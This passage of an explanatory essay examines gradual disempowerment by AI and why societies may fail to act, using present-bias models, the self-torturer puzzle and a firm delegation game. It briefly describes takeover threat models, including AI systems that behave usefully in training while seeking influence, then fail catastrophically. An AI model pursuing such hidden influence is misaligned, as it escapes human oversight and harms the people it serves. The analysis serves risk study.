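# Why slow, incremental risks from AI go unaddressed: present bias and collective inaction

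## What a slow loss of human control would be, and four reasons it might meet no response

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI incrementally replaces people, without a coordinated takeover by AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea under that name in a paper released in January 2025 and published later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. CBS News covered the idea for a general audience in October 2026, in an article headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

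The process consists of many acts of delegation, in which people hand over to AI systems tasks or decisions that they used to handle themselves. A bank lets an AI system decide on small loans. A ministry lets one draft replies to complaints, and a few years later lets it settle them. Each step may benefit whoever takes it, and no single step gives anyone much reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues worry that together these steps could permanently leave humanity without influence over its own institutions.

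A slow danger gives people more time to see it coming than a fast one does, but they still might not stop it, for at least four reasons. They may not notice the change, they may notice it and put off acting, they may want to act and fail to coordinate, or they may have grounds for waiting. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one of these can be useless against another.

### How replacing people could weaken their influence

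The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the argument of Kulveit and colleagues into six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well.
2. Several things keep them that way: elections, what consumers choose to buy, and the fact that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
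3. Systems that depend more on AI and less on people will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may win important roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this widens the gap.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to another, as when powerful companies bend a government to their purposes.
6. People could therefore lose influence step by step, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

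Human control rests mostly on the need for human labour. Everybody recognises voting as a form of control, but the need for labour also gives people control as a by-product. A government that lives on taxes from wages, and that depends on soldiers and clerks to carry out its orders, has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Because this dependence wasn't designed as a safeguard, people are unlikely to protect it.

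Duvenaud links this to history, arguing that liberal democracy spread because countries whose people had schooling and a say in government outdid their rivals in war and production. If he is right, automation removes the pressure that produced democracy. But if democracy now survives mainly through law, habit and people's attachment to it, citizens might keep control of a state that no longer needs their work, and the third claim would be much weaker. Whether they would is probably the largest open question in the argument.

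*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares an AI-driven economy with present-day rentier states, countries whose governments live on oil revenue rather than on their citizens' labour. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says their citizens are poor because their governments have no incentive to look after them. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich and spend heavily on their people, which weakens the example. What their citizens mostly lack is political influence, and that is closer to the worry about AI than poverty is.

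80,000 Hours also describes how the handovers might happen. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters gain power, and their success encourages competitors to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are drifting away from what is good for people may appear only after that. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, and no AI has disobeyed. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think the problem would remain even if alignment succeeded and AI systems faithfully pursued the goals of the people who operate them.

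Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer secure what they need, even food and shelter. Growth can hide a relative loss. In a hypothetical economy that grows tenfold while the share of spending people control falls from 90 to 20 per cent, the amount they control would still more than double, and most households would say they were doing well.

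Duvenaud expects a period much like this, possibly a long one, in which services improve, most prices fall and people live comfortably beside a growing machine economy. He expects the frightening phase later, when the economy has doubled enough times that land or energy becomes scarce again and a family's use of an acre has to compete with everything machines could do with it. Owning land might not protect people then. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits that this is one of the less clear parts of his account, since property rights might hold and keeping people alive would cost little. It is therefore less certain that relative disempowerment would become absolute than that the relative loss would happen.

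Losing influence is also different from losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Other writers speak of lock-in, when earlier choices have become very difficult or impossible to reverse. A country that runs its tax office on AI but could hire and train human replacements within a year is not locked in. The main thing to monitor is therefore the ability to take tasks back, which can decay without any visible event, for instance as experienced staff retire and nobody trains successors.

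### Slow drift, slow collapse and sudden takeover

Most writing on catastrophe from AI has been about something faster than a slow loss of control. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current understanding or methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, because such a system would very likely pursue the wrong goals. In this scenario people face an adversary, and there is a point after which they have lost.

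Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls that the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. Accumulative risk is the risk of catastrophe from many smaller harms that add up and weaken a society, rather than from one decisive event. Her examples, which people usually treat as AI ethics issues, are disinformation, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. These harms interact, and each leaves institutions a little less able to absorb the next. Eventually the society crosses a threshold beyond which damage becomes sudden, severe or irreversible, and a moderate shock is then enough to make it collapse.

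Her illustration is a thought experiment about a "perfect storm" in 2040, which she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Its figures are hypothetical. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and forged material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, earlier disinformation turns the blackout into civil unrest, governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

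Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

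Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easily confused, but they could go unaddressed for different reasons. The steps in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario are harms, and people complain about each one at the time but may miss how the harms connect. She thinks experts make this worse by using separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, which leave gaps where harms can build up unobserved. The steps towards gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can be benefits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about a path that runs from generally capable AI, through the displacement of human labour, to the loss of human autonomy, noting that people may welcome the initial hazard for the good it could do. Gradual disempowerment also needs no triggering event in Kulveit and colleagues' account, and it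 could end without a crash, in an orderly and prosperous world that people no longer direct.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, anticipated both papers. It described a catastrophe in two parts, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang." In the whimper, trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly but badly for the goals behind them. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and to raise a person's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. For a while, people notice when a measure no longer serves its purpose and fix it. But as the systems grow more complex, the fixes themselves need automated trial and error, and human reasoning loses its influence over where society is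 going.

The bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training can favour such systems by accident, because scoring well in training is a good way for them to gain influence. They behave usefully until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off a chain of automation failures that people cannot recover from.

Christiano wrote that nobody would step in partly because there may be no single point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. People will be getting richer for a while, and educated observers will honestly disagree about whether the situation is any worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states may slow AI sharply, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. A strong response may not come until a medium-sized failure gives a clear warning, and a society that is good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized one.

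"Gradual" refers more to control being lost step by step than to how long the loss takes. Christiano was worried even about a transition of several years, and thought that faster progress would make every part of it worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram has no units on its time axis. A five-year shift would feel slow to anyone living through it week by week, but it would be over before many legislatures had finished a major law. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future combines slow and fast loss of control, with people getting some way into gradual disempowerment and then losing control abruptly, through a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover.

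Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and Christiano offer arguments and scenarios but do not measure the process they describe. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such scenarios implausible because they leave out the opposition that large changes usually provoke. Evidence can still help answer the question of what would keep people from acting if the scenarios were roughly right.

### Four explanations for inaction

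**People do not notice.** Each year's change is small, and people compare it with the previous year's arrangements instead of those of a generation ago. This is called a shifting baseline, where people's sense of what is normal drifts towards what they have recently experienced. Attention is also limited, so a slow loss of influence has to compete with wars, prices and elections for salience, meaning its rank among the problems people consider important. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, expects AI to make this competition more uneven, because systems that select information that holds attention will favour short, emotionally intense stories over structural problems.

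If this explanation is right, we would expect people to underestimate how many decisions have already passed to AI, and few to be worried. We would also expect worry and action to rise together once somebody publishes a clear measure of the change. The remedy would be better information, such as the metrics of human and AI influence in the economy, culture and politics that Kulveit and colleagues call for. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. If the public were already alarmed and little had happened as a result, that would be evidence against this explanation.

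**People notice and put off acting.** Sahoo's argument overlaps with this second possibility. An institution may know that preventing a general economic collapse would do far more good than managing a visible employment crisis, and still move its money to the visible crisis.

Economists distinguish discounting from present bias. Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same cost or benefit today. A person who discounts steadily may do little for the future, but will stick to whatever plan they make. Present bias is extra weight on the immediate moment, beyond steady discounting, and it makes people reverse their own plans when the time to act comes. For example, someone sincerely intends to start saving next month, and a month later still intends to start the month after. A ministry could behave the same way. It might plan to start training staff next year who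 could run the tax office without AI. When next year arrives, the cost is immediate and the benefit is still far off, so the ministry postpones the training another year.

One would expect safeguards to have distant start dates and to be postponed as those dates approach. One would also expect more support for action in general than for the particular measure due this month. More information would change little, since these people already know about the risk. Commitments that are hard to back out of might help, such as a rule that takes effect unless a legislature votes to stop it. Sahoo recommends constitutionally protected prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change, so that they cannot be spent on the latest crisis.

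Sahoo also ran a simulation in which ordinary safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only delayed the point of no return. It came after 15 to 20 years without the safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with them. These numbers come from a model of a hypothetical world after the arrival of human-level AI, so they illustrate Sahoo's reasoning but do not test it.

**People want to act and cannot coordinate.** In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. Imagine ten insurers whose managers would all prefer an industry in which people decide difficult claims. Whichever firm automates first can charge less and take the others' customers, so they all automate. Nearly every account of gradual disempowerment includes this kind of competitive pressure. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise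 to keep humans in charge but have no workable way to slow automation while rivals press ahead, and that voters will elect one such candidate after another and be disappointed every time.

A coordination game is milder than a collective action problem, because each party wants to do its part provided that enough others do theirs. If customers cared who decided their claims, an insurer might be glad to keep human staff as long as most competitors did too, and would automate only for fear of being the last to do so. The two situations look the same when everyone is automating, but a coordination game is easier to escape. Credible public promises may be enough, because nobody gains by breaking them while the others keep theirs. In a collective action problem, every party is still tempted to defect after promising, so the parties need something that changes their incentives, such as an enforceable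 law, a tax, or a treaty with inspections.

Both versions predict that concern will be common and that people will say they would accept limits if others did too. They also predict that restrictions that one company or country adopts alone will be weak or short-lived, and that restraint will be easier where there is little competition or there are few parties. Deferral predicts none of this, since a present-biased decision-maker would delay even without rivals.

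**People wait on purpose.** Waiting can be reasonable, though the other explanations treat inaction as a failure. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important, but says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and lists several reasons to give it low priority. Advanced AI might help people solve it, provided they avoid the other risks. AI that is not scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There may be no good solutions yet. And some futures that look like disempowerment might be good, such as a flourishing society managed by benevolent AI. Opinions vary widely. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, though that figure covers more than the gradual route. Someone who doubts the whole argument has no reason to pay for safeguards, and someone who is unsure may prefer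 to learn more before choosing among them.

The value of waiting depends on being able to act later. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so, and Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before people lose their practical power. Lock-in can make an otherwise minor delay very harmful. Not knowing where the threshold lies makes research into it more valuable, but also raises the chance of crossing it while the research is going on.

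If people are waiting on purpose, we would expect them to be funding research and monitoring, to be able to name the evidence that would change their minds, and to act when it arrives. We would also expect inaction mostly among people who doubt the risk, with convinced people doing much more. Suitable remedies are research, measures that are easy to reverse, and conditions for action that the parties agree on in advance, though it may turn out that no remedy is needed. Deliberate waiting is the hardest explanation to distinguish from deferral, because a procrastinator would also say "we need more evidence". The best test is whether people stated their conditions beforehand, and what they did once those conditions were met.

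More than one explanation can hold at the same time, for different people. Most of the public may not have noticed the problem, while a minister postpones acting on it, a chief executive feels unable to move alone, and an economist thinks the case unproven. One explanation can also follow another. A government might sensibly wait for better evidence, then find when it arrives that its industries depend so heavily on AI that only an international agreement would let it act. Mistaking one explanation for another can lead to a remedy that fails or does harm. Publicity adds to managers' worries but does little to solve a collective action problem among their companies. A binding commitment that would help a procrastinator could hold a careful decision-maker to the wrong rule.

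## How one decision-maker keeps putting off action

A decision-maker can know about a slow danger, intend to deal with it, have no rivals to worry about, and still never act. Economists explain this with present bias. Philosophers have described how someone without present bias can also reach a terrible outcome by taking a long series of steps that each seem worth taking.

### Steady discounting and present bias

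The standard model in economics is exponential discounting. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a cost or benefit by the same factor, δ (delta). If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 is worth 90 if it is a year away and 81 if it is two years away. Because the factor is constant, a person's ranking of two future benefits stays the same as they get closer. Someone who would rather have 100 in year five than 105 in year six will still prefer the 100 when year five arrives.

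Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula with a second factor, β (beta), which reduces the value of everything except the present:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the person's well-being now, u₁ is their well-being one period from now, and so on, and U is what they try to maximise. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting again. If β is 0.8 and δ is 1, the next period and a period ten years away both count for 80 per cent as much as this one. The person favours only the present over other periods, and each later period gets that extra weight when it becomes the present.

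Present bias leads people to reverse their own plans. *Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025) gives the example of a household with a β of 0.7 and a monthly δ of 0.95. The household would take $100 now over $120 in a month, but it prefers $120 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. After twelve months, the $100 is available immediately, so the household takes it instead of waiting another month for the $120.

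The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 to describe how a generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. Laibson later applied it to conflicts within one person. Because the formula was originally about generations, it is less strange to apply it to governments, which also leave unfinished work to their successors.

### A worked example

How long a present-biased person delays depends on whether they foresee their own bias. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two extremes, a naive person who believes they will have no present bias in future and a sophisticated person who knows exactly how biased they will be. Both have the same preferences today.

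Suppose the ministry that wants to train staff who could run its tax office without AI would pay 10 million for the training this year. Experienced instructors are retiring, so the price rises by 10 per cent a year, and the legal deadline is year 4. The benefit comes after the deadline and is the same whenever the ministry acts, so only the costs affect the timing. Assume β = 0.8 and δ = 1.

A ministry with no present bias compares 10 with 11, 12.1 and 13.31, and trains the staff in year 1. The table shows how the two biased ministries see the choice.

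| Year | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, as the naive ministry sees it | Naive choice | Cost of waiting, as the sophisticated ministry sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 | Wait | 0.8 × 13.31 = 10.65 | Act |
| 2 | 11 | 0.8 × 12.1 = 9.68 | Wait | 0.8 × 13.31 = 10.65 | Would wait |
| 3 | 12.1 | 0.8 × 13.31 = 10.65 | Wait | 0.8 × 13.31 = 10.65 | Would wait |
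| 4 | 13.31 | Deadline | Act | Deadline | Would act |

In year 1, the naive ministry can pay 10 million now or 11 million next year. The later cost feels like only 8.8 million, so it waits, sincerely planning to act in year 2. In year 2, the 11 million is due immediately, while paying 12.1 million a year later feels like only 9.68 million, so it waits again. The ministry delays three times in total and pays 13.31 million, a third more than if it had acted in year 1.

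The sophisticated ministry works backwards from the deadline. Seen from any earlier year, acting in year 4 costs 10.65. In year 3 the ministry would wait, because acting then would cost 12.1. In year 2 it would know that waiting means acting in year 4, and it would still wait, because acting in year 2 would cost 11. So in year 1 its choice is between acting immediately at a cost of 10 and acting in year 4 at a cost of 10.65, and it acts immediately.

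Foresight doesn't always eliminate delay. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone must skip one of four Saturday films to write a report, and the films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. With a β of one half, the naive person writes the report in the last week and misses the best film, the sophisticated person writes it in the second week, and an unbiased person writes it in the first.

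Ordinary discounting can also produce a long delay. In year 1, a ministry with no present bias but a δ of 0.85 would value the four costs at 10, 9.35, 8.74 and 8.17. It would also train the staff in year 4, but it would have said so from the start. An observer could tell it from the naive ministry by comparing what each one announced with what it did.

### Delay without a deadline

If there is no deadline and the cost keeps rising by 10 per cent a year, the naive ministry never acts, because next year's cost always feels like 88 per cent of this year's. If the trained staff are worth 30 million to the ministry, the cost exceeds that in year 13, and from then on even an unbiased adviser would say it was too late.

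A sophisticated ministry would accept a two-year delay, because 0.8 × 12.1 is 9.68, but not a three-year delay, because 0.8 × 13.31 is 10.65. It therefore waits only when it can count on acting within two years, and it will train the staff in year 1, 2 or 3. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) found the same pattern in a model where delay means missing out on benefits instead of facing higher costs.

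They also considered people who know they are biased but underestimate how much. In the ministry's case, officials whose true β is 0.8 but who expect it to be 0.82 in future will act within three years. If they expect 0.83, they will never act, because they believe their future selves would tolerate only one year's delay, and they themselves are willing to wait two. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any underestimate, however small, leads to endless delay in some situation, although in a given situation a small enough one does no harm.

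Another of their results, which matters for ambitious reforms, is that offering people a better option can lead them to do nothing. People choose which task to do by its long-run benefit, but they decide whether to do it today by comparing its immediate cost with what they would lose by a short delay. A basic safeguard might cost 2 and bring a benefit of 1 a month, while a thorough one costs 20 and brings 3 a month. With a β of 0.8, putting off the basic safeguard for a month feels like a saving of 0.4 and a loss of 0.8, so officials adopt it at once if it is the only option. Putting off the thorough one feels like a saving of 4 and a loss of 2.4. Officials who can choose either will plan the thorough safeguard, because it is worth far more over the years, and never get round to it. This assumes that they can adopt only one. If the basic safeguard can be a first stage of the thorough one,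 they can avoid the problem by starting with it.

A person can keep putting off action for only so long. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that people sometimes learn from repeated failure, but suspect that they learn slowly and don't apply the lesson to other kinds of tasks.

All of this concerns tasks that are unpleasant now and useful later, as safeguards usually are. Delegation to AI often brings a benefit now and harm later, and in such cases an office that foresees its own impatience can do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose an office will adopt an AI system once, and the versions available in years 1 to 4 have the same values as the films: 3, 5, 8 and 13. An unbiased office waits for year 4. Now let β be one half, so that later benefits count half as much as immediate ones. A naive office expects to wait for year 4, but in year 3 it takes 8 because the later 13 feels like 6.5. A sophisticated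 office knows it would give in that year, so in year 2 it would take 5 rather than wait for an 8 that feels like 4. Because it foresees this as well, it takes 3 in year 1 rather than wait for a 5 that feels like 2.5. Officials who say "we'll automate this sooner or later anyway" may be predicting their own behavior correctly and automating too early because of that prediction.

### Commitment devices

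A commitment device is anything people use to restrict or penalize their own later choices. Homer's Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A more ordinary example is a pension plan with penalties for early withdrawal. Laibson points out that most household wealth is difficult to spend quickly. American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, over two-thirds of it in things like houses, pensions and private businesses. People have other reasons for owning those, so the figure measures how much commitment is available rather than how much people want.

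In Laibson's model, a consumer has to start selling the illiquid asset one period before getting the money. This wait helps because present bias adds weight only to immediate rewards. A similar rule for AI might require an agency to give a year's notice before closing a human-run office, so the savings would not be immediate when officials made the decision.

Laibson also suggests that financial innovation may have reduced American saving by making assets easier to cash in. AI could affect organisations similarly if it removes the slow hiring and reorganisation that used to delay the benefits of a decision to replace people.

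Penalties also work. In the worked example, a fine of slightly more than 1.5 million for missing year 1 would make the naive ministry act, because at 1.5 million the discounted cost of waiting, 0.8 × (11 + 1.5), equals the 10 million cost of acting now. When the cost of a task varies unpredictably and only the person doing it knows the cost, some delay is sensible, and a flat penalty would punish it. For procrastinators in that position, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, find that the best penalty typically grows as the delay gets longer.

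But naive people see no need for commitment devices and don't ask for them, so somebody else has to impose the fine. People who do want one may not be able to make it binding. Laibson explains that a person who signs a contract forcing them to save can renegotiate it later, and that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the loss a breach causes. A legislature is even less able to bind itself, since it can repeal its own rules. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change. These would be harder to repeal, but they would also need a supermajority to pass and would be just as hard to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

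### Ruin by small steps

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a problem that doesn't depend on present bias. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either stay at his current one or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but at the highest settings he would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.

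Each week, moving up looks like the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that the man's preferences form a loop: he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. He has full information, his preferences don't change with time, and nobody is competing with him.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied this to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006). Environmental damage often builds up from effects that are each negligible. Andreou argues that even a perfectly united group could ruin its surroundings this way, just as Quinn's man ruins his life, whereas most explanations of environmental damage involve people whose interests conflict. The philosopher Luke Elson extends the point to public policy in *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading,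 2026). A small rise in British aviation taxes puts some people out of work and makes almost no difference to the climate, so each such measure seems to do more harm than good.

Delegation to AI can have this structure. Suppose an agency makes a thousand kinds of decision and hands over one each week. Every handover saves money, and nobody could point to the week in which humans lost control of the agency. The comparison is imperfect because some handovers, such as command of a weapons system, are large and obvious, and because the agency can take decisions back for a while, which Quinn's man can't. The agency is worse off in another respect, because nobody can try out a society in which AI makes nearly all the decisions, the way he can try out setting 1,000 beforehand.

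Defenders of standard choice theory reply that the man is mistaken to prefer every next step. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, discuss a version of this argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the man tries each setting many times and describes how it feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. The difference is real even though he can't feel it on any one occasion, and he should weigh it against the money. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, adds that each extra $10,000 is worth less to him than the previous one, so at some setting the money stops making up for the added pain. Economists reason in the same way about the best level of pollution.

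If this reply is right, the problem is poor measurement. An agency could address it by tracking how often its staff successfully overrule the AI, or how long they would need to do the work themselves, and by treating even a tiny decline in their ability as a reason against the next handover.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this covers every case. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. A smoker who enjoys every cigarette equally faces the same trade-off each time, so there is no cigarette at which the risk begins to outweigh the pleasure. Handovers might be similar. If each one carried an independent 1 per cent chance of making the loss of control permanent, the chance of permanent loss after 200 handovers would be about 87 per cent, even though the last was no more dangerous than the first.

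Even knowing the best stopping point might not settle whether to stop there. Budolfson imagines someone who is at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single offer to go one setting further. Accepting can still look reasonable, because the offer pays $10,000 for a trivial amount of extra harm.

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Elson applies this to climate targets, arguing that governments should stick to 2°C even though it is somewhat arbitrary. Budolfson objects that someone at setting 0 has little idea where to stop, because they have never lived with the pain or the money, and they may recognise the best range of settings only after passing most of it. Andreou's later work proposes a looser rule, in which the man sorts the outcomes into categories, such as fantastic and terrible, and never ends up in a worse category than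 he had to, even though wherever he stops, he would prefer to go one step further. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think he needs a plan, so long as he turns down enough offers in time. Similarly, someone writing a memo can't name the second at which browsing the web becomes too much, but can still stop early enough to finish the memo.

These philosophers disagree about what is rational, but they agree that nobody should keep taking steps until disaster merely because each one looks good. For AI, this is an argument for limiting the combined effect of the systems as well as checking each new one on its merits, because a procedure that approves them one by one could approve all thousand. One such limit would be a minimum number of staff who can do the work unaided.

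The two theories also differ on whether delaying a limit makes it easier to accept. Present-biased officials should accept a limit much more readily if it starts in two years. The delay should make little difference to officials in the self-torturer's position, because one more step looks just as good to them when it is two years away.

### How much delay present bias can explain

The values of β in these examples are illustrations. Experiments that offer people money at different dates tend to estimate β close to 1, which means little present bias. Experiments that ask people to schedule tedious work tend to find more. That is plausible, because someone who receives money today may not spend it for weeks, whereas work is unpleasant while they do it. Building a safeguard is more like the work than the money, but the experiments mostly involve choices about a person's own next few days or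 weeks.

In the worked example, the naive ministry delays only if β is below 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. With a β of 0.95, it would train its staff in year 1. But the example assumes one decision a year. If the ministry could start the training in any month, the cost would rise by only 0.8 per cent from one month to the next, and any β below about 0.99 would lead to delay. A slight bias can therefore explain years of delay if the decision comes up often and the people making it keep believing they will act next month.

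Decision-makers who foresee their own present bias can limit the damage it does. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat a loss of (1 − β) ÷ β, as a share of the task's cost, as the most that a single episode of giving in can cause. That is 25 per cent when β is 0.8 and about 5 per cent when it is 0.95. If costs rose by 10 per cent a year, a sophisticated ministry would wait at most about 28 months with a β of 0.8 and six months with a β of 0.95. If costs rose by only 1 per cent a year, it might wait 22 years with a β of 0.8, but would still lose no more than a quarter of the task's cost. Over decades, present bias does serious harm mainly when people misjudge their own bias or when the cost jumps at a threshold they didn't foresee.

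Uncertainty about a hazard can also produce behaviour that looks like present bias. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show this in *Why wait?*, which also notes that discount rates measured in laboratories predict behaviour elsewhere poorly. Suppose there is some yearly risk that a promised benefit will never arrive, and people know only that the risk averages 10 per cent. If the promise is still good after ten years, the risk was probably low all along. In one standard version of the calculation, the sensible discount rate falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent after ten years. Someone who discounts like this is less patient about the near future than the distant future, but isn't making a mistake.

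Applying β to a government adds further uncertainty. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may leave a burden to a successor out of self-interest, without any present bias. A cabinet can also act in a present-biased way because its members differ in patience. On the other hand, governments have budgets, auditors and statutory deadlines that individuals lack. Present bias could plausibly explain some official delay over AI, but the laboratory evidence can't show how much.

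### When waiting is reasonable

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce the timing of many decisions to one rule, which is to wait while the reward grows faster than you discount it. For a loss the rule reverses, and waiting is better while the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate. If it always does, someone who discounts at a constant rate will postpone the growing loss forever. Tannira and Bettencourt call this "a seemingly 'rational' but ruinous course" and compare it to runaway debt.

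Waiting is more attractive if it brings information. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 this year and 11 next year. There is an even chance that the danger is real, and by next year everyone will know. If it is real, going without the safeguard will eventually cause a harm of 40, so the safeguard would still be worth buying at 11. Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 5.5 on average, because half the time the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary. The difference of 4.5 is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

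This calculation assumes that the safeguard will still work next year. Let q be the chance that the change becomes irreversible in the meantime, in which case a real danger does its full harm of 40. The average loss from waiting is then 5.5 + 14.5q, which is more than 10 once q is above 31 per cent. If the harm is 200 instead of 40, a q of about 5 per cent is enough. Uncertainty can therefore favour acting early, even for someone who thinks the danger may well not exist. Whether it does depends on which is harder to undo, the safeguard or the harm.

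Waiting also doesn't always provide more information. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between an option with a known payoff and an untested one that might be better. Trying the untested option has a downside at first, but it is the only way to find out whether it is better, and impatient people try it too little. If a tax office has never tested whether it can run for a week without its AI, its staff won't find out from another year of normal operation. Similarly, the man in Quinn's puzzle can learn what it is like to live with a setting only by moving up to it, and then he can't go back.

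There is usually an option between acting fully and doing nothing. In the example with a harm of 40, suppose the ministry could keep the change from becoming irreversible by retaining a small trained team for the year, at a cost of 1 million. Waiting would then cost 6.5 on average, which is less than acting now and, if q is above about 7 per cent, less than waiting without the team. Paying for the team while postponing the full programme is therefore consistent with waiting for evidence, but letting the last experienced staff retire gives up the option of acting later, which made waiting worthwhile.

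## Why many parties fail to stop what each would prefer to stop

The ministry with the tax office could have trained its staff at any time, and only its own impatience stopped it. But the managers of a company with competitors may be patient and well informed and still hand over decisions that they wish nobody were handing over, because holding back alone would cost the company money and change very little.

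### A delegation game

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to let AI systems take over their important decisions. A firm that delegates gains 3 from lower costs and faster work. It also does harm worth 5 by weakening human control over an economy that all ten firms rely on. Each firm, including the one that delegates, bears 0.5 of that harm.

A firm that delegates gains 3, and its share of the resulting harm is only 0.5, so it ends up 2.5 better off than if it had not delegated. This is true whether none of the other nine firms delegate or all of them do, because the harm it suffers from their choices doesn't depend on its own. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. But if all ten firms delegate, each gains 3 and suffers 5 in harm, 0.5 from each firm's choice, which leaves it at −2 instead of the 0 it would have if none delegated.

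Every firm can do this calculation beforehand, but knowing the answer doesn't help, and promises don't help much either. If a firm trusts the other nine to keep their promise to hold back, it can get 2.5 by breaking its own. If it expects them to break theirs, it can expect to end at −4.5 by holding back and at −2 by delegating.

The game is a special case of the automation model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). The harm in that model is lost demand. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue. Competition, which normally protects customers, causes the damage here because each firm bears only part of the loss it causes. With ten firms, that share is a tenth. A monopolist would bear the full 5 and would not automate for a gain of 3. With two firms, each bears 2.5 of the harm it does, so both automate and both end at −2.

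In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms automate only some tasks. Suppose AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income. Firms in a very competitive market would then automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

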